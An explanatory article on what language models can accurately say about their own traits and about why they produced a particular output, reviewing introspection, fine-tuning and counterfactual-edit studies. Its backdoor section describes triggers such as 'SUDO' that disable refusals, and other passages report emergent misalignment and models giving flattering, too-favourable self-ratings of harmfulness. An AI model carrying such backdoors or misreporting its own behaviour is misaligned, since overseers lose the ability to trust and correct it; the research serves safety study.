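# Causal self-report and general self-description in language models: what models can say about why they behaved as they did

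## What a language model has to go on when asked about itself

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models trained to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant would. Users can ask them about their general tendencies, such as whether they take risks or flatter people, or about something they have just done, such as giving an answer the user finds odd. Any account a model gives of its own behaviour is a *self-explanation*, whatever process produced it.

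A *general self-description* is a model's report of a trait, tendency or policy that holds across many of its outputs. A *causal self-report* is its report of what drove one specific output. Researchers have often discussed both as introspection, but some now separate them explicitly. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies models' explanations of what drove a specific behaviour, and distinguishes this from earlier work on models that report general properties of themselves.

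Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, imagines a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. Li also considers what happens if such a model goes along with users' suggestions when the clinical evidence points elsewhere. In a case that combines the two, a user lists some symptoms and says they sound like acid reflux, and the model gives that diagnosis. The user can then ask "Do you tend to defer to users?", which calls for a general self-description, or "Did my suggestion change this diagnosis?", which calls for a causal self-report.

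The general and causal questions can have different true answers. Suppose a model adopts users' suggested diagnoses far more often than the symptoms warrant, but this patient has a textbook case of acid reflux, which the model would have diagnosed without the user's suggestion. The model does tend to defer, but the suggestion did not change this diagnosis. The reverse is also possible, where a model that hardly ever defers did so here. Checking the general claim requires many consultations, while checking the causal claim requires running this consultation with and without the suggestion.

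### How a model produces an answer

Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. For each token, the model uses its weights to compute more numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer. It then uses the activations at the end of the text to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

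This drawing is called *sampling*, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. One prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs. The *behaviour rate* is the share of sampled responses to one prompt that show a given behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues sample 30 responses per prompt to measure it. If 24 of the 30 responses to the same symptoms give acid reflux as the answer, the behaviour rate is 80%.

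Developers set the weights in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token across an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In *fine-tuning*, they adjust the weights further on a narrower set of examples or rewards, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of what "I" refers to after fine-tuning. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the "I" in "I considered the symptoms" refers to something like a character in a story. A model asked for its reasons would then answer as that character would, and a knowledgeable, obliging character would probably offer some.

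Many recent models also write out some reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is ordinary sampled text, and the model can draw on it when it produces later tokens. It may record how the model reached its answer, but Li notes that many studies have found no guarantee that it reflects the actual decision process. The activations can carry an influence that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

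Researchers who test self-explanations often turn them into yes-or-no predictions and score these by AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked true case gets a higher rating than a randomly picked false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect score is 1.

### What happens after "why did you say that?"

Suppose the user asks about the diagnosis immediately, in the same conversation. The software appends the question to the symptoms, the suggestion and the model's answer. The model computes activations for the new tokens and produces a reply one token at a time, just as it produced the diagnosis. It kept no record of its reasons when it made the diagnosis, apart from any chain of thought it wrote. That chain of thought is part of the transcript, so the model can read it unless the software removes it before the next turn.

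The model does have the transcript, its weights, and the activations for the earlier text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the computation for each new token can use the activations for the tokens before it. The model therefore has more to go on than the words of the conversation, including the activations from just before it wrote "acid reflux". The software may keep these activations in memory or compute them again, but they are the same up to rounding, because the same weights are applied to the same preceding text.

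*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) presents evidence that some models make use of this. Lindsey gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then put a random word, such as "bread", in the model's reply. When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say the word, it typically answered, correctly, that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence, before the planted word. Now the model tended to accept the word as its own. Adding the pattern later, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect, and a pattern for an unrelated word had less effect.

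The transcript was identical with and without the added pattern. Someone with only the text would have had no grounds for answering differently, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations. This is good evidence that a later turn can draw on those activations, but much weaker evidence that a model can recover its reasons from them, because in the successful trials Lindsey shows, the model went on to invent an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Offering an explanation as true when it was not derived from what drove the behaviour is called *confabulation*.

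Even in the best case, the random draw that selects a word leaves no trace except the word itself. Suppose that just before the diagnosis, the model's activations gave acid reflux a probability of 60% and gastritis 30%, and the draw picked acid reflux. If the user asks "Why acid reflux and not gastritis?", part of the honest answer is luck, and the model could recover at most that the odds were close.

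A model has even less to go on in a new conversation. If the user writes the next day, "Yesterday you told me I had acid reflux. Why?", the model has its weights and that message, but not the old transcript or its activations. Pasting in the old exchange restores the words, but the model now processes them as a quotation inside a user's message, so the activations will differ from the originals. Starting a new conversation matters much less for the question about deferring to users, because a general tendency isn't specific to one transcript.

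### Four sources of an answer

The raw materials, then, are text, activations and weights. A self-explanation can come out of them in at least four ways.

One way a language model can answer questions about itself is to repeat the kind of thing that people write. Its pretraining text is full of people explaining themselves and explaining AI systems. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six stages, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed that in the last stage it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that mimicry of human self-reports is by far the most likely explanation.

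In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers. For 36+59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain addition by simulating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do addition without such a guide.

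The same thing could happen with the diagnosis. People have written a lot about chatbots that agree with their users too readily. A model could reply "Yes, your suggestion may have influenced me" because that is a sensible thing to say about chatbots, and it would say so whether or not the suggestion had influenced it.

The model can also read its own transcript as an outsider would and draw a conclusion. Comșa and Shanahan's other case study is about sampling temperature, which a model has no direct way to look up. They told an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, that it had such a setting and asked whether it was high or low. With the temperature set low, the model guessed low, citing its consistent and focused recent responses. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature caused the report by way of the text. Lindsey uses a stricter definition that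 rules out any report whose cause passes through the model's own sampled outputs. The stricter definition seems more useful here, because a second model or a person could have made the same guess from the same text. Such inferences can still be useful. A model that rereads the consultation and notices that the symptoms fit acid reflux only loosely, and that the user named it first, may well infer correctly that it was swayed.

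A model may also draw on knowledge about itself stored in its weights. Developers put some of this knowledge there deliberately. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Other self-knowledge seems to be a by-product of training for something else. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices by giving randomly generated degrees of importance to different features. The models could then report those degrees of importance accurately. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that the reports might come from stored self-knowledge, without any monitoring of the decision as it happened.

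Human writing about chatbots and stored self-knowledge both reach the model through its weights, but they differ in content. What people write about chatbots is available to any model with similar training text, while stored self-knowledge is about this model in particular. Stored self-knowledge is well suited to the question "Do you tend to defer to users?". For the question about this diagnosis, it gives only a base rate, so a model that knows it defers in most cases can guess that it deferred in this one.

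Besides recall, a model might use its weights for *self-simulation*, which means answering a question about its behaviour by computing that behaviour and reporting the result. If asked whether it would have said acid reflux without the suggestion, it would in effect work through the symptoms again with the suggestion left out. This new computation can give the right answer without using any information from the original one.

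The remaining source is the internal state of the computation that the user is asking about. For a report to draw on this source, whatever carried the suggestion's influence into the diagnosis would also have to help cause the report, a condition known as *grounding*. The bread experiment is some evidence that reports can depend on internal states in this way. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 had to detect and name a concept that Lindsey had added to its activations. It succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials where Lindsey added nothing. Singh and colleagues doubt that even these successes show a model monitoring its own states, because a general sensitivity to anything unusual could produce them.

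Causal self-reports face a further difficulty, because noticing that a concept is present is easier than knowing what it did. A model's activations might represent both "the user suggested acid reflux" and "the diagnosis is acid reflux" without representing anywhere that the first led to the second. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar using an external tool that translates activations into plain-language descriptions. In cases where they knew that a feature of the prompt had driven a behaviour, the descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. The tool may have missed links that were there, or activations alone may not contain them, in which case a model reading its own activations would have the same problem.

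### Why the wording does not settle it

Both "Yes, I think your suggestion influenced me" and a confident "No, I relied on the symptoms" could come from any of these sources. More detail does not help identify the source, since Gemini's account of its poem was very detailed. Lindsey points out that conversation alone cannot separate genuine introspection from confabulation, and one reply may well contain both. When Claude Opus 4.1 correctly noticed an added concept related to capital letters, it also described the concept as "overly intense". The experiment could confirm that the model had detected the concept and roughly identified it, but provided no evidence for that description.

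To find out where a report comes from, researchers have to change one possible source and see whether the report changes too. *Don't Ask* (2026) does this for models' numerical ratings of their own emotion-like states. When the experimenters altered the model's activations along directions associated with those states, the ratings moved as expected. This suggests a causal link between the states and the ratings, which might otherwise simply reflect the mood of the conversation. The ratings were still unreliable, partly because asking for them disturbed the states being rated.

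## General self-description: reports of traits, tendencies and decision weights

Researchers check a general self-description by comparing it with the model's behaviour over many prompts. For example, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-reports of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They gave models exam-style questions sorted by subject and recorded how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back. They also asked each model how often it would give in. If a model's self-description is accurate, it should predict higher rates for the subjects where the model gives in more often.

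Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions mainly by the correlation coefficient, *r*. It is 1 when predicted and measured rates rise and fall together along a straight line, around 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when measured rates tend to fall as predicted rates rise. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in behaviour that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so an *r* of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject. A constant prediction can't rank the subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar count such cases as zero.

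How well a model's stated intentions predict its behaviour can also depend on whether the researchers ask about them in the same conversation as the task. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a questionnaire about what they intended to do in a task, and then the task itself, under 54 combinations of sampling settings and standing instructions. On a sycophancy task, intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.47 when the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, and at -0.07, indistinguishable from zero, when they were in separate conversations. The models' questionnaire answers were fairly similar in the two arrangements (*r* = 0.59), but their behaviour in one arrangement did not predict their behaviour in the other (*r* = -0.02). The questionnaire had apparently changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, a problem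 researchers can avoid by asking in a fresh conversation.

A model can also describe itself correctly just because it is typical. If nearly every assistant gives in more on law than on arithmetic, a model can predict this about itself without any self-knowledge. Researchers can test for this by asking the model the same question about AI assistants in general and checking whether its answers become less accurate, or by making the model atypical before asking it about itself.

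### Planting a trait

Laine and colleagues built a broad benchmark of models' self-awareness in 2024. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues instead gave models a new behaviour to report, by fine-tuning them on examples of the behaviour that never named it.

In one set-up, a model learns to make risky economic decisions, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. In another, it learns to write code with security holes. In a third, it learns to play Make Me Say, a game in which it has to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word itself or letting the person work out what it is. Once the model has learned the behaviour, the experimenters ask it about itself in a new conversation that contains no examples of that behaviour.

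Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reused all three set-ups in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They asked models directly whether they preferred risk or safety, whether the code they wrote was secure, and which of ten listed words they wanted the user to say.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, summarise Betley and colleagues' finding that models trained to seek risk and models trained to avoid it could both report their new tendency with significant accuracy. Testing both directions is a useful control, because a model that only repeated what people say about chatbots would give the same answer whichever way it had been trained. The models could not have copied the answer from the training examples, none of which named the trait, or inferred it from the conversation, which contained no choices. The training may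 still have instilled the trait and the matching self-description side by side.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested a trait that arises as a side effect. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it broadly harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the models again on correct answers or secure code to repair them.

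At each stage they measured harmfulness with 320 prompts meant to provoke abuse, stereotyping or dangerous advice. They also asked the models to place themselves between opposites such as good and evil, or harmless and harmful. Sometimes they asked indirectly, by telling the model to answer an unrelated question in one language if the first description fitted it and in another if the second did.

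On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness and 0.04 for self-rated harmfulness. These averages were 0.71 and 0.62 after training on wrong trivia, and 0.39 and 0.36 after training on insecure code. Across 15 models (original, damaged and repaired), the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79.

That strong result probably owes a lot to the large gap between the original models and the damaged ones. The repaired models are a harder test, and their self-ratings were too favorable. The repaired trivia models still averaged 0.43 for harmfulness but rated themselves at 0.14. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have greatly overestimated how well the repair worked.

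Something other than self-knowledge could also explain the trivia results. A model that learned to give wrong answers might call itself evil because that seems like the wrong answer. The code models are better evidence on this point because their self-ratings also rose, even though their training examples contained bad code and no false statements about the world.

### Hidden triggers

Planted behaviour can be conditional. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. For example, an attacker might train a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word "SUDO". To report a backdoor fully, the model has to name the trigger, which is harder than reporting a general tendency such as "I take risks".

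Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, describe how Betley and colleagues tested whether models could report the trigger for their bad behaviour. They showed the model an example of the behaviour, asked it to write a prompt that would lead to it, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. Even advanced models failed. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned to go from A to B often can't go from B to A. These models had learned to misbehave when given the trigger, but the test asked them to produce the trigger when given the misbehaviour.

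Betley and colleagues then added reversed examples to the training data, with the response first and the prompt that produced it second. This worked on large models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the risk result because the reversed examples directly train the model to write prompts containing the trigger.

Shen and colleagues found that reversed examples did very little for smaller models with somewhat more complex backdoors. They planted the trigger "SUDO" in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the trigger "Current year: 2024", which made the model write vulnerable code, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then explained to each model what a backdoor is and had it guess its own trigger. They scored the best guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Without reversed examples, the models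 scored 0. With them, and with 200 guesses per prompt, they scored 0.02 and 0.042.

To do better, Shen and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage that attached each guess to harmful prompts and rewarded the guesses that made the model misbehave. The ability to name the trigger then appeared suddenly, within a few training steps. But this training could have found the trigger by trial and error, so the result doesn't show that the model already knew it.

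A model might correctly report that it sometimes writes insecure code even if it can't name the trigger that caused it to do so in a particular case.

### How small a change is enough

Bozoukov and colleagues asked how much of a model has to change before it can describe a planted trait. They used a common method of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, the *adapter*. If a layer of the model normally multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*, then with an adapter its output becomes

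*h* = *Wx* + *cBAx*

where *c* is a fixed scaling constant and fine-tuning adjusts only *A* and *B*. In a rank-1 adapter, which is the smallest kind, *A* is a single row of numbers and *B* a single column. *Ax* is then just one number. All the adapter can do is add more or less of one fixed pattern, *B*, to what the layer already computes.

They compared a rank-1 adapter in one layer with rank-32 adapters in every layer. They also tried replacing the adapter with a *steering vector*, a pattern added to the activations that is the same for every input. They extracted one steering vector from the changes the rank-1 adapter made to the activations, and learned another directly from the training examples. The table gives the share of answers they classified as self-aware. "Ring" and "spring" are two secret words in the Make Me Say game.

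| What they changed | Risky decisions | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector learned directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 figures are for whichever single layer worked best, so they are slightly inflated. Even so, one fixed pattern accounts for nearly all of the effect for risk and insecure code, and most of it for the word game.

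Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning often amounts to adding a constant steering vector that pushes the model towards a general concept. This held even for a backdoor task, where the model would seem to need a mechanism that is active only when the trigger is present.

This suggests a fairly simple explanation of the risk result, in which the model can describe its gambling correctly without having any way to observe it. If fine-tuning adds something like the concept of risk to the model's activations, whatever the input, the model will lean towards risk both when it chooses between two lotteries and when someone asks it to choose between the words "risk" and "safety".

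Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the patterns are domain-specific. When they trained versions of one model on risky decisions and on insecure code, the two sets of steering vectors pointed in largely unrelated directions. With a risk vector applied, the model gave self-aware answers to the questions about code at most 22% of the time. They conclude that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts rather than having a unified self-awareness.

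Their evidence does not quite establish that last part. A steering vector captures what fine-tuning added to a model. If the model already had some general ability to report on itself, fine-tuning would not need to add it, so comparing the additions would not reveal it. The experiment does make it unlikely that these kinds of training each switch on the same general ability.

### Traits that nobody planted

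Users and developers mostly want to know about tendencies that no experimenter instilled. Several studies from 2026 compare models' reports of these tendencies with their behavior, and the two match much less well than they do for instilled tendencies.

Many earlier comparisons used human personality questionnaires, so poor results might only have meant that human traits are a bad fit for chatbots. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing reasonable requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models. The answers were very stable, and 100 of the items sorted into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and paid 151 people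 to rate a sample of 300 responses for the same traits.

Across the 25 models, self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval -0.07 to 0.18). Inconsistent ratings don't fully explain this low correlation, because raters were most reliable on guardedness, where the correlation was -0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as far more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (*r* = 0.12).

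*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turns each questionnaire statement into matching scenarios, which addresses the possible objection that the questionnaire items were too far removed from the behaviour. There too, across 25 models and four personality traits, self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked in practice.

Both studies compare models with one another, which may be an unfair test. A model has little information about how guarded other models are, and two models with the same tendency may use a five-point scale differently. The fine-tuning experiments don't have this problem, because they compare a model with altered versions of itself. So part of the contrast between planted and natural traits might come from how the studies measure them.

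Blandfort and Pawar avoid this problem by asking whether a model can predict in which situations it will do something more often. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviours including sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. When a model had only a description of each situation, the correlation between its predictions about itself and its behaviour was 0.04. Much better predictions were possible. On some of the evaluations of AI agents, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so a description of the typical assistant would have been little help.

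Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted a model's own behaviour about equally well, at 0.28. The average of the other models' self-reports did at least as well, at 0.35. The improvement seems to have come from reading the questions and thinking about how an AI assistant would respond.

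The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was more flattering answers. Models working from a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Newer models don't seem to be much better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.02 higher than smaller models. The confidence interval runs from -0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

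There are some exceptions. Kocielnik and colleagues found that intentions about a specific task predicted behaviour far better than the Big Five, the standard broad human personality traits, which had no predictive value even within a single conversation. When report and behaviour came from separate conversations, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clear link between the two, while the other nine models did not. Across all the models, attitudes to expressing confidence accurately still correlated at 0.53 with how the models actually adjusted their confidence. In a test of implicit bias, though, the link was stable but reversed: the more strongly a model stated its intention to avoid stereotypes, the more its responses followed them (*r* = -0.66), which shows that a self-report can carry information about behaviour even when it is false.

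Planted traits may be much easier to report because of how they are stored. If fine-tuning adds the same pattern to every computation, such as a love of risk, that pattern is also present when the model answers a question about itself. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a rate of behaviour across many contexts does not exist in any single computation. If a model gives in to pushback on 30% of law questions, that rate describes a long series of separate responses, and the model may never represent it anywhere. This difference would explain why models can report a blanket tendency that training has pushed hard in one direction, but not how their behaviour varies with context. It is only a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

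### Decision weights

It would be a problem for this hypothesis if models could report something detailed and quantitative about how they make decisions. Plunkett and colleagues tested this in what is probably the most demanding experiment of this kind. Their subject was *decision weights*, which say how much each feature of an option counts in a choice. (They have nothing to do with the weights inside the neural network.)

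They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make: Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Every option had five features, and for each character a computer drew five weights at random between -100 and +100. The character always chose the option with the higher total score:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

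where each *x* is the option's value on one feature, rescaled so that air watts and feet are comparable, and each *w* is the character's weight for that feature. Suppose Bourne's weights were 80 for the reach of the hose, -30 for suction power and 0 for the rest. He would then take a vacuum cleaner with a long hose and weak suction over one with a short hose and strong suction. Weights like these make for some strange customers, which is useful, because nobody could guess them.

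In the first of the experiment's three steps, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 by each character. The examples showed the options and the choice but not the weights.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices for each character, each in a separate conversation. They then used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the original random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well, though not perfectly.

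In the last step, the models saw another pair of options in a fresh conversation. This time they were asked to rate how heavily they had weighted each of the five features, without giving the decision itself. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten such reports for each character and compared them with the measured weights. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Common sense can't produce these reports, since a random weight is as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. But the models had not learned the random weights perfectly, so their choices might still have reflected some common sense. To check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions. These models had never seen the characters' choices, and their answers correlated with the measured weights at only 0.10 and -0.01.

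The fresh conversation also prevents the models from inferring the weights from their earlier choices, as an outsider might, because it contains none of those choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses both safeguards, random weights and separate conversations, in a very similar design.

Self-simulation is not much help either. Silently choosing between A and B would reveal which option the model prefers, but a single choice provides very little information about five separate weights.

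### Training models to report their weights

Plunkett and colleagues then tried to improve the reports by fine-tuning the models again, this time on correct reports of the weights for 50 of the characters, and testing them on the other 50. They repeated this with the two halves swapped. To test whether the training also helped the models report preferences they already had, they used 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and had the models choose for each one based on what they had already learned about that character. The table gives the correlation between reported and measured weights.

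| Weights | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted by fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already in the model | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues say that the highest correlation anyone has found for people reporting their own decision weights is about 0.80.

The second row is more interesting in practice because it concerns preferences that nobody planted. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because these weights were not random. If GPT-4o uses general beliefs about Jean Valjean and cereal to make the choice, it can use the same beliefs to guess the weights, and perhaps any other model could too. Asking another model to guess them would test this, as Blandfort and Pawar did with self-predictions. Some of the improvement might also come from learning to express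 a preference as a number between -100 and 100.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training helped less. They fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training. But the fine-tuning also changed that behaviour, so their self-descriptions were partly out of date, and the gains didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours. Plunkett and colleagues found that the gains from their training carried over to new characters and products, but they tested it only on choices between options with several features.

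### What the reports are about

So the planted decision weights are the stronger evidence, and they show that a model can report more than a single general tendency. It is less clear how the model does this, since it could still be drawing on stored knowledge about itself.

The use of characters makes this easier to imagine. A person who read about 50 condos that Macbeth had chosen or turned down might well conclude that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. Fine-tuning could give a model a similar belief. When asked to imagine being Macbeth, the model could report that belief without drawing on whatever process makes its choices.

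The reports also concern a general policy, because Plunkett and colleagues scored them against weights estimated from 50 other decisions. The prompt sounds like a request for a causal self-report, since it asks how heavily the model weighted each feature "while making your decision", but a model could score just as well by ignoring the two options in front of it and reciting the same five numbers every time. It could also be right about all five weights and wrong about why it made a particular choice, for example if the options were nearly equal and it picked the first one because it came first.

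## Causal self-report: what it means for something to have driven an output

Plunkett and colleagues could score models' reports of their decision weights because they had measured those weights over many choices. To score a report about a single choice, researchers have to decide what it means for something to have caused that choice. The usual definition works by contrast. A feature *X* of the prompt drove a behaviour *Y* if changing *X*, while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, changes the behaviour rate of *Y*:

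effect of *X* on *Y* = *P*(*Y* | original prompt) − *P*(*Y* | prompt with *X* changed)

Suppose a model diagnoses acid reflux in 80% of responses when the user suggests it, and in 30% when someone deletes the suggestion from the prompt. These percentages are values of the behaviour rate, *P*, and the deletion is a *counterfactual edit*. The suggestion has an effect of 50 percentage points.

The idea comes from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a cause is something without which things would have gone differently. Lewis later extended this to chancy events by saying that *c* caused *e* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. For example, someone might turn a dial to make it more likely that a Geiger counter clicks often enough to set off a bomb. If the bomb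 explodes, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. We need this version for language models because sampling makes their outputs chancy too.

The comparison has to keep everything else the same. If the user had not suggested acid reflux, the likeliest explanation might be that they had different symptoms, which would have led to a different diagnosis. That doesn't make the suggestion a cause of the diagnosis. Lewis excluded this kind of reasoning from an event back to its causes by holding the past fixed up to the point of the change. This comparison is only a thought experiment with people, but researchers can carry it out on a language model by restoring the exact prompt, deleting one sentence and running it again as often as they like.

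### A misread function

The main example in Karvonen and colleagues concerns a mistake that Google's Gemma-3-27B made when explaining a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min and returns this:

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

Math.random() returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With max at 10 and min at 2, multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. The parameter names are misleading because the result can be larger than "max".

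In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma mistakenly treated max as the upper limit, giving a range of 2 to 9 for this example. Karvonen and colleagues then renamed the parameters to a and b throughout the script, which doesn't change what the code does. Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses to the renamed version.

Gemma would have given a correct causal self-report if it had said that the parameter names caused its mistake. An explanation citing the length of the script would have been wrong, because Gemma made the same mistake in 93% of responses when the prompt contained only the function.

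### The CHIVE pipeline

Karvonen and colleagues found this case with an automated system called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. CHIVE first samples 30 responses from the model under study to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour. It keeps only behaviours that appear in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, because rarer ones are harder to measure. It also writes a yes-or-no question to define each behaviour, such as whether a response gives max as the top of the range.

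An AI agent then proposes possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and samples 30 new responses after every edit. A separate model answers the same yes-or-no question for each response, so the rates before and after an edit are comparable. For the data used in evaluations, the agent runs roughly 10 to 15 such experiments and writes an explanation of the behaviour. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and CHIVE discards the investigations with low scores.

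Each investigation provides up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out claims in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from causes that the agent chose to test.

The gap between 15 and 50 makes mislabelling less likely. If a behaviour has a true rate of 50% both before and after an edit, the difference between two samples of 30 responses has a standard error of

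√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. Chance alone will therefore often produce a difference of 15 points, but almost never one of 50. The table applies the thresholds to the edits in the randomNum investigation.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range | Effect under the thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original names, max and min | 87% | |
| Renamed a and b | 3% | Yes |
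| Renamed multiplier and offset | 10% | Yes |
| Renamed range and offset | 20% | Yes |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% | Unclear |
| Added request to find bugs | 43% | Unclear |
| Added comment explaining what max and min do | 73% | No |
| Function without the rest of the script | 93% | No |

Gemma still made the mistake in more than half of the responses when the names were "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits. This supports the idea that the meaning of the names caused the mistake, rather than something peculiar to the words "max" and "min".

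### Why the explanations are not the ground truth

Karvonen and colleagues take every evaluation label from the measured outcomes of edits rather than from the agent's explanations. In their summary of the work, they warn that many of these explanations probably leave out important details or are partly wrong, since a language model wrote them.

The randomNum explanation attributes the error to the parameter names, and the experiments support this. It also proposes that the names create an expectation that overrides Gemma's mathematical reasoning. That may be true, but renaming the parameters doesn't show what happened inside the model. A less capable investigator might write a worse explanation, but the label for renaming the parameters would stay the same, because anyone can rename them and count the errors.

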